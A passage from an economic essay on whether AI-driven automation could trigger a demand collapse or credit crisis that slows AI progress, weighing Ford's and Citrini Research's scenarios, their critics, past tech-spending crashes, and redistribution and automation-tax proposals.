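Ford's argument is strongest when automation comes suddenly. Over decades, new luxury industries or public spending might make up for what workers no longer buy, but a company can dismiss half its office staff in a month. In *Why I think Robin Hanson is wrong*, Ford (2009) described what might follow if many companies did this at once.

In his scenario, a technical breakthrough lets businesses automate quickly, and unemployment passes 15 per cent. Consumer confidence and tax revenue plunge. Firms that lose sales either fail or cut costs by automating more jobs. By the time unemployment reaches 20 per cent, homeowners see that house prices are falling and that they will probably lose their own jobs. They reason that lenders cannot evict everyone, so they stop paying their mortgages and hoard the money. Tenants stop paying rent for the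 same reason.

Credit fails because of what these people expect, and many of them still have jobs, so the crisis could begin when machines have taken only a minority of jobs. Hanson conceded only that such a sudden change would be disruptive. Ford asked how the economy could survive "in the short run", but the technology paradox requires a lasting slump, because a temporary one would only delay a singularity.

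### How a credit crisis reaches AI companies

A small loss at a bank can cause a much larger fall in lending. For example, a bank might have lent 100, of which 90 is depositors' money and 10 is its own. Regulators require its own money to equal at least a tenth of its loans. If defaults cost it 5, it has 95 in loans but only 5 of its own money, so it must raise new capital or shrink its lending to 50.

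A crisis can also lead firms that still have plenty of customers to cut investment. Take a data centre that costs 100 to build and earns 30 a year for five years. If investors require a return of 10 per cent, those earnings are worth about 114 today, so the company builds it. In a crisis investors might require 20 per cent, which reduces the value of the same earnings to about 90. The company then cancels the project, although it has lost no customers. Once investors accept 10 per cent again, the project is worth building unless its expected earnings have fallen for good to below about 26 a year.

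### The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), the essay that introduced "Ghost GDP", contains the fullest recent version of Ford's scenario. It is written as a memo from June 2028, and the preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

The trouble starts in software, where AI agents become good enough at coding that companies can build programs they used to buy. Software firms have to cut their prices. They also charge per user, so a client that dismisses 15 per cent of its staff cancels 15 per cent of its licences. The software firms respond by cutting their own staff and buying more AI. Other employers of office workers do the same, and at first profits and share prices rise.

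Most displaced workers find worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and thousands like her push down the pay of existing drivers. People who still have office jobs begin to save more in case they lose them. Spending from savings hides the damage for two or three quarters, but the economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027.

Then the losses spread to lenders. Private credit funds, which are non-bank lenders, have financed buyouts of software firms on the assumption that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. These loans default, and life insurers own many of them. When regulators tighten the rules, the insurers have to raise capital or sell assets in a falling market, and a crash follows in November 2027.

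In the memo, unemployment is 10.2 per cent by June 2028, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies is 38 per cent below its peak of October 2026. San Francisco house prices have fallen 11 per cent in a year. The greatest worry in the memo is the $13 trillion mortgage market, because lenders assumed that borrowers would keep roughly the same incomes for up to thirty years. But missed payments are still well below their 2008 level.

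Some of the figures look too high. Citrini Research estimates that a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 per cent, and that white-collar workers account for about 75 per cent of that spending. If the 2 per cent who lost their jobs stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall directly by only about 1.5 per cent, unless they had been unusually big spenders. At least half of the estimated fall must therefore come from people who are still employed, so the scenario depends heavily on them cutting back out of fear.

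Unlike Ford, Citrini Research does not expect weak demand to slow spending on AI. In its example, a company that spent $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget quadruples while its total costs fall by $15 million. Chip makers report record sales during the recession, and the largest technology companies still spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres.

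This growth has a limit. Each dollar the company saves on wages adds 50 cents to its AI budget, so replacing the entire payroll would bring the budget to $55 million. After that, the budget could grow only if the company had more income to spend.

The memo also says that an AI agent can do the $180,000 product manager's work for $200 a month. At that price, a company could replace $30 million worth of product managers for about $400,000 a year, but in the example it spends an extra $15 million. The company might run far more agents than it had employees, but if it did not, AI suppliers would earn very little from the layoffs and the investment boom would be much harder to sustain.

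The scenario's timing also makes it poor support for the technology paradox. By 2028 the best AI systems in the memo are "substantially smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". That is close to superintelligence, so the crisis comes too late to prevent it. *Citrini's scenario is a great but deeply flawed thought*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes the related objection that the scenario assumes the safety problems of superintelligence have been solved.

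### Citadel Securities and the economists reply

The Dow Jones share index fell about 800 points on the Monday after the essay appeared. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this was perhaps the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), two days after the essay. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the firm as Ken Griffin's market maker, meaning that it continually buys and sells securities so that others can trade. Neither side was neutral. Citrini Research writes for investors, and its co-author Alap Shah is an investor and former Citadel analyst, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. Citadel Securities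 makes its money in the markets the essay had unsettled, and its reply carries a notice that it is not investment research.

The reply put unemployment at 4.28 per cent and AI investment at $650 billion a year, about 2 per cent of American GDP. Job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11 per cent in a year, and the share of adults using AI at work every day was fairly stable. These figures show that the crisis had not begun by February 2026, but they are weak evidence about 2028, because most of the damage in the scenario comes later.

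Citadel Securities also argued that automation would limit itself. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power, and the extra demand would raise its price. Once a machine's work cost more than a person's, firms would stop replacing people. This limit would protect jobs without discouraging AI investment, because a high price for computing power would give investors a reason to build more of it.

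For a lasting fall in demand, according to the reply, five conditions would have to hold:

- Firms adopt AI much faster.
- AI replaces nearly all labour.
- Governments do not respond with taxes or spending.
- New investment absorbs hardly any of the extra profits.
- Computing power grows without limit.

An ordinary recession would not require everything on the list. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a three-point fall in the labour share was enough to cause a slump when the central bank did nothing. The list is more convincing as an account of what a permanent decline would require.

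Most economists who responded were sceptical. Brad DeLong, whom Josh Barro quotes, called the move from good news about productivity to bad news about the economy "a conjuring trick, not an argument". The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) complained in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* that without an explicit model nobody could tell why the economy crashes. He thought a financial crisis set off by failing businesses was possible but unlikely. Albrecht, who thinks falling prices limit a downturn, added that anyone who predicts a spiral has to explain why they would fail to do so.

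Debt could be the explanation. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman wrote that AI could cause a recession only if the people and firms it harmed were so deep in debt that they had to cut spending by more than the winners raised theirs. He saw no evidence that they were, but mortgages are a reason to take this exception seriously. If a tenth of the $13 trillion in mortgage debt went into default and lenders lost 30 per cent of that tenth, the loss would be $390 billion. Government-backed companies such as Fannie Mae guarantee a large part of American mortgages, so the state would bear much of the loss, and banks would have less reason to cut lending than in the earlier example.

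In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Chen (2026) models the spiral as a formal stress test that includes new jobs as well as lost ones. The outcome depends on how quickly AI improves, firms adopt it and new work appears.

If every 100 layoffs reduce sales enough to cause 50 more, those 50 cause another 25, and so on until the total settles at about 200. If every 100 cause 80 more, the total settles at about 500. The total keeps growing until something else stops it only if every 100 layoffs cause at least 100 more. For American unemployment to rise from 4.3 to 10.2 per cent, roughly ten million more people would have to be out of work. If every 100 layoffs caused 50 more, AI would have to displace about five million of them directly, not counting those who found new jobs.

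Anil Kashyap of the University of Chicago doubted that companies could move that quickly. He suggested that anyone who works in a large organisation ask whether it could change course so fast. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reported his comment along with a poll of finance experts on whether an AI productivity boom would substantially reduce the share prices of firms with many office workers. Weighted by confidence, 10 per cent agreed, 29 per cent disagreed and 61 per cent were uncertain. The poll was about share prices, so it is only indirect evidence about a recession.

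### What central banks and governments can do

In a financial crisis, a central bank can cut interest rates, lend to banks that have lost access to other funding, and buy mortgage securities to stop their prices from falling. Citrini Research accepts that these measures can repair the financial system but argues that they cannot make human work valuable again.

If the product manager has a 30-year mortgage of $600,000 at 6.5 per cent, she pays about $45,500 a year. That was a quarter of her old salary, but it is slightly more than she earns as a driver. Refinancing at 3 per cent would cut her payments to about $30,400, which is still two thirds of her income, so low interest rates alone would not let her keep her house.

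A central bank can prevent a slump without rescuing every borrower, however, by keeping total spending high enough. Lower interest rates also encourage firms and other households to spend. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the central bank turns the slump into a boom by cutting rates, unless they reach their floor near zero. Cowen wrote on Marginal Revolution that getting stuck there would take "a pretty miserable environment for investment". Heavy spending on data centres is close to the opposite, but the danger of getting stuck would grow if that spending stopped.

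Central banks could also cut interest rates too late, or cut them too far and cause inflation, if they relied on their old benchmarks. The economist Simone Lenzu argues that AI can change how prices respond to supply and demand even when the usual measures of spare capacity look the same. AI may also shift the interest rate that keeps the economy in balance.

Fornaro and Wolf expect a central bank to struggle on its own, because it faces inflation at first and may later be unable to cut interest rates any further. They therefore suggest that governments subsidise employment or cut taxes on labour. Both policies make workers cheaper to employ, which limits inflation, and support workers' incomes. Governments can also borrow and spend directly when private demand falls.

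In the scenario, American tax receipts fall 12 per cent below official projections because most federal revenue comes from taxes on people's pay. At the same time, more people need support. The United States borrows in its own currency, so it could run large deficits, as it did during the pandemic. The bigger obstacle in the memo is Congress, where the parties argue over two rescue bills while the crisis deepens.

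Some countries would have fewer options. In the memo's scenario, India loses much of the more than $200 billion a year it earns from exporting computer services, the rupee falls 18 per cent in four months, and the government opens talks with the International Monetary Fund. India can print rupees but not the dollars it needs for imports. A crisis there could be severe and long, but it would do little to stop AI research in the United States or China.

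### How long technology spending fell after past crashes

The technology industry has survived two large crashes since 2000. The Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology shares, fell 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002. The crisis of 2008 and 2009 brought mass mortgage defaults, which also occur in Ford's scenario.

The table gives rounded figures, not adjusted for inflation, from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the National Science Foundation and the National Venture Capital Association. Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies.

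| | Peak | Low | Passed the old peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crash of 2000–2002** | | | |
| Worldwide chip sales | $204 billion (2000) | $139 billion (2001) | 2004 |
| Research and development by American firms | $202 billion (2001) | $194 billion (2002) | 2004 |
| American venture capital | $105 billion (2000) | $20 billion (2003) | 2018 |
| **Crash of 2008–2009** | | | |
| Worldwide chip sales | $256 billion (2007) | $226 billion (2009) | 2010 |
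| Research and development by American firms | $291 billion (2008) | $279 billion (2010) | 2011 |

Firms cut research spending by only about 4 per cent each time, and it passed its old peak within three years. But if it had kept growing at its pre-2008 rate of about 8 per cent a year, it would have reached about $366 billion in 2011. It was $294 billion, about three years behind that trend.

Venture capital fell by four fifths after 2000 and took 18 years to recover, partly because the peak had been so extreme. An AI company that depends on new investors might fare more like the start-ups of that period, while one with a profitable older business could keep its researchers. AI progress might then continue, but more slowly and in fewer companies.

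A fall in AI shares could reverse Ford's order of events by causing a slump and cutting AI investment before automation had displaced many workers. Krugman notes that the technology boom of the 1990s caused a recession only when it ended. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute argues that rising share prices have so far supported American spending more than AI construction has, and that both are fragile.

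In the Citrini scenario, American unemployment by June 2028 is about as high as it was in 2009, but shares have fallen less. In 2009, unemployment peaked at 10 per cent, and shares fell to 57 per cent below their earlier high. If AI research suffered as firms' research did then, a singularity might arrive about three years later.

Ford's 20 per cent unemployment is closer to that of the Great Depression, when the American rate reached about 25 per cent in 1933. Yet the economic historians David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg found that manufacturers' laboratories employed about 11,000 scientists and engineers that year, up from about 6,000 in 1927, and nearly 28,000 by 1940. Companies expanded research despite mass unemployment, but they could still expect their customers to return to work eventually. Investors would not expect that if they believed automation had ended most paid work for good.

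## Whether redistributing income removes the obstacle

If automation ends most paid work and investors stop funding new technology as a result, a government could give people an income that does not depend on work. Ford's conclusion holds only under the present economic rules, and he himself proposes such an income in a chapter of *The Lights in the Tunnel*.

### Ford's plan to recapture lost wages

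Ford imagines a distant future in which machines have taken at least three quarters of today's jobs. Part of what firms used to pay in wages goes to owners and managers, and part goes to customers through lower prices. Ford would recover the first part with taxes on businesses, capital gains and high incomes, and the second with a sales tax or value-added tax. The government would keep this money separate from its ordinary budget and pay it directly to consumers.

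He gives the example of a product that costs $100 to make.

| | Today | Automated, no new tax | Automated, with Ford's tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages of ordinary staff | $40 | $10 | $10 |
| Existing taxes | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Tax to recapture wages | $0 | $0 | $30 |
| Other costs | $45 | $35 | $35 |
| Total | $100 | $60 | $90 |

Ford points out that the firm still saves $10 per unit, so it has a reason to keep improving its technology. But if the firm cut its other costs to $35 and kept all its staff, it would also pay $90 ($40 + $15 + $35). A tax that recaptures every dollar of lost wages therefore leaves the firm no reason to replace anyone. If part of the $35 pays for the machines that do the staff's work, keeping the staff is cheaper.

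Ford suggests taxing businesses somewhat less than this and raising the rest from consumers, so that firms keep "a meaningful incentive to innovate". Another solution would be to base each firm's tax on how automated its whole industry is. In an industry with hundreds of firms, one firm's layoffs would hardly change its own tax.

Ford proposes "virtual" jobs, in which people earn more by acting in ways that benefit society. He opposes paying everyone the same amount for doing nothing because he thinks it would give people no reason to improve themselves. Education would count most, and people might earn money by reading books, with software to test whether they had understood them. Community work, journalism and environmentally responsible choices would also pay. A National Incentives Board, independent like the Federal Reserve, would set the rates. While some ordinary jobs remained, people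 would share them and the government would top up their pay.

None of these conditions is needed to sustain demand, and people who failed to meet them would have less to spend. But people would need to trust that the income will last, or they would save it, as Ford expects frightened workers to do.

### How much income a government would have to move

In the earlier example of a demand collapse, the labour share falls from 60 to 20 per cent, investment stays at 23, and output drops from 100 to 56. Owners spend half their income and workers spend 95 per cent of theirs, so each unit that the government moves from owners to workers adds 0.45 to consumption. Keeping output at 100 requires 18 more units of consumption, so the government would have to move 40. At that level of output, 40 is half the owners' income and equals the wages that workers lose when their share falls.

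The government could transfer less if firms invested some of the owners' savings. If investment rose from 23 to 32, for instance, a transfer of 20 would be enough.

### Which policies change the incentive to automate

A policy can restore demand without changing any firm's decision to automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tested the main proposals in their model of competing firms. In the earlier example, seven firms automate 65 per cent of their tasks, although they would jointly do best by automating 35 per cent. The table shows the results of the model's formulas for that example.

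| Policy | Share automated | Best for the firms jointly | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | 65% | 35% | Everyone receives the same payment, so sales rise by the same amount whatever a firm does |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% | The tax takes the same fraction of every profit, so the most profitable choice stays the same |
| Workers receive half the profits | 64% | 35% | Workers spend part of the profits in the sector, so each firm bears slightly more of the loss it causes |
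| Retraining, so that displaced workers recover 65% of their income instead of 30% | 67.5% | 52.5% | Each layoff costs the firms fewer sales |
| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 35% | 35% | Each firm pays for the sales that its layoffs cost its rivals |

Basic income raises demand if the money comes from people who would otherwise have saved it, but it leaves automation unchanged. In the long run it may increase automation, because higher sales attract new firms and each firm then bears a smaller share of the lost demand. Retraining halves excess automation, from 30 percentage points to 15, although firms automate slightly more overall. Only the tax on each automated task eliminates the excess.

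Firms would not voluntarily share profits with their workers. If one of the seven firms gave its workers a dollar, the workers would spend 50 cents of it in the sector, and only about 7 cents would come back to that firm.

The profit tax result is less reliable outside the model because a real profit tax can discourage firms from buying machines, especially if they cannot deduct the full cost immediately.

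Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas admit other limits. They judge each policy only by whether it corrects the problem of lost customers, and leave out administrative costs, effects on the labour market and political obstacles. Their finding on basic income applies to an equal payment for everyone, whereas payments made only to displaced workers would work more like retraining. To collect the automation tax, a government would need to know how much each firm had automated, and a country that introduced the tax on its own could drive automation abroad. The right rate would also change, rising if AI became more productive than people and falling as displaced workers found good jobs.

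The tax rate does not have to be exact. In the example, a tax of 0.15 would recover three quarters of the profit that the firms lose by automating too much. But a tax of 0.60 would reduce automation to 5 per cent and leave the firms no better off than with no tax.

### What this means for the technology paradox

If Ford's remedy, a basic income, kept demand up, it would remove the obstacle he saw to a singularity. Firms would have customers and would keep automating, and in the example they would still spend 0.195 per task on AI.

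The loss of customers by itself reduces spending on AI by about 7 per cent, from 0.21 to 0.195 per task. The automation tax would cut it from 0.195 to 0.105, or by 46 per cent, so the tax would slow AI far more than the problem it corrects does. AI companies would earn less from replacing workers and might have less to spend on research.

The tax on automation would probably not stop progress. If the cost of AI fell from 0.30 to 0.10 per task, firms would automate 55 per cent of their tasks despite the tax. The tax would also not apply to AI that replaces nobody, such as a system that finds a drug no human team could have found.

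### A share in AI companies for everyone

Imas prefers to spread the ownership of capital. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, would hold shares and pay every citizen a dividend, as the Alaska Permanent Fund does. If more of a country's income went to capital, the dividend would grow. Imas would not let people sell their stakes, because anyone who sold in an emergency or because of a scam could end up with neither wages nor income from capital. He argues that such a fund would help with both a shortage of spending and a shortage of saving, since it would give families money to spend while keeping their assets invested.

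In the model of the seven firms, the dividend would work like a basic income, raising sales without changing the incentive to automate. Imas adds that a fund avoids the harm that taxes on AI companies could do to investment. Whether it does depends on how the fund gets its shares. Investors lose nothing if the fund buys them at the market price, but then the government has to raise the money, and taking the shares without paying would itself be a tax.

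In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would impose a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. He estimates that the resulting sovereign wealth fund would be worth $7 trillion, and that an annual dividend of 5 per cent would give each American more than $1,000.

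Such a dividend would cost about $350 billion a year, or roughly 1 per cent of American GDP. If the labour share fell by ten percentage points, the dividend would replace only about a tenth of the lost wages, although the fund's shares might be worth much more by then. Ramzanali (2026) notes in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not make a profit, so the fund might have to sell some of its shares to raise cash for the dividend.

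According to Roll Call (2026), the tax would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, and younger companies would owe it once they reached that size. Suppose investors are considering putting $100 million into a start-up they expect to be worth $150 million when it crosses the threshold. The tax would leave them with $75 million, so they would not invest. Critics quoted by The Center Square predicted that the bill would drive AI companies abroad.

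The fund's managers could also use its voting shares to block company decisions, and Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. If the managers did this, a political choice would slow progress, however many customers the companies had.

### Taxing what people buy from AI

In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) propose shifting taxation from wages to consumption. They accept a tax on the tokens (small pieces of text) that AI models process when consumers use chatbots, but would exempt businesses. They oppose taxes on robots and computing power for now, because these would discourage investment. Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, which had no say in the analysis.

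This advice conflicts with the automation tax because the two proposals address different problems. Korinek and Lockwood want to raise revenue while harming growth as little as possible, and they do not consider the customers whom firms take from one another. Their consumption tax would leave the incentive to build AI almost intact. But in the slump that Ford fears, owners save a large part of their income, and a consumption tax would not tax what they save. In the example of a demand collapse, it would apply to only half of what owners earn.

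Korinek and Lockwood also suggest taxing economic rents, which are returns above what an investor needs to make a project worthwhile. Monopoly profits are one example. A tax on rents could reach the owners' savings without deterring investment, if the government could tell rents from ordinary profits.

Taxes on consumption or profits would raise little revenue if AI systems ran companies themselves and reinvested nearly everything. A government might then have to tax the systems' growing wealth directly. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood treat this as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a lake, since a higher tax today leaves less to grow. The best rate depends on how patient people are.

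### Proposals and laws in 2025 and 2026

American politicians proposed several such measures in 2026. In *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to tax large AI companies on either their AI revenue or the value of the tokens they sell, whichever is higher. The tax rate would rise with unemployment, and the money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and care. The bill would therefore support demand and make automation more expensive.

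A fixed-rate tax on AI revenue does less to limit automation and protect jobs as AI gets cheaper. In the example, the ideal tax is 0.30 per task, which equals the price of the AI, so the rate would have to be 100 per cent. If the price fell to 0.10, the same tax would require a rate of 300 per cent.

Senator Mark Kelly's "AI Horizon Fund" bill would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies and spend the money on programmes for workers and higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*). The benefits would act like retraining in the model because they replace part of a lost wage.

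In April 2026, OpenAI published its own proposals, including a public wealth fund partly financed by AI companies, safety nets that start automatically and trials of a 32-hour working week (The Next Web, 2026). It also suggested higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and "taxes related to automated labor" (Fortune, 2026). The last suggestion is notable because OpenAI sells automation, but the document doesn't commit the company to anything, and chief executive Sam Altman called it a starting point.

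Few of these ideas had become law. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, report that Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. The tax makes computing more expensive but does not replace anyone's wages. South Korea's earlier "robot tax" worked through a tax credit for investment in automation. Faivre and Cen cite research suggesting it could be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

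### Whether governments would act in time

Imas may be right that governments would act before output fell, because voters would probably notice lost jobs and lower pay well before a fall in GDP. Taxing AI was also already popular in 2026. In two polls that Ramzanali cites, 64 per cent of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies, and 69 per cent of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI. Political organisations published both polls, so the wording may have favoured those answers.

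History gives some support to this view. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, describes the welfare state, the modern income tax and value-added tax as responses to major economic changes, though he adds that they sometimes came late. Congress can also pass tax bills quickly, because a procedure called budget reconciliation requires only a simple majority, but the president could still veto them.

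Ford wrote that lobbyists would probably defeat even a modest plan to use the tax code to create jobs, but he expected business owners to accept higher taxes once the alternative was a catastrophic fall in demand.

The example of a demand collapse casts doubt on that second prediction. Owners keep 40 of an output of 100 with the transfer and earn 45 of an output of 56 without it, so they do better in the slump. They would gain from the transfer only if weak sales also reduced investment, from 23 to below about 20.5. Even then, each owner would prefer the others to pay for it.

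Falling wages would also make redistribution harder to fund. About three quarters of American federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, so if total wages fell by a third, revenue would fall by about a quarter, and Congress would need to tax something else or borrow to replace it. Companies could respond to higher taxes by moving abroad, and governments that feared this might wait for others to raise taxes first.

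But Ford could still be wrong even if governments acted late. A collapse in demand leaves machines idle, and a government could bring them back into use by starting to pay people an income, provided that the machines still work and people trust the payments to continue. Progress would stop for good only if governments refused to do this year after year, even though most voters had lost their wages and the idle machines could produce far more.
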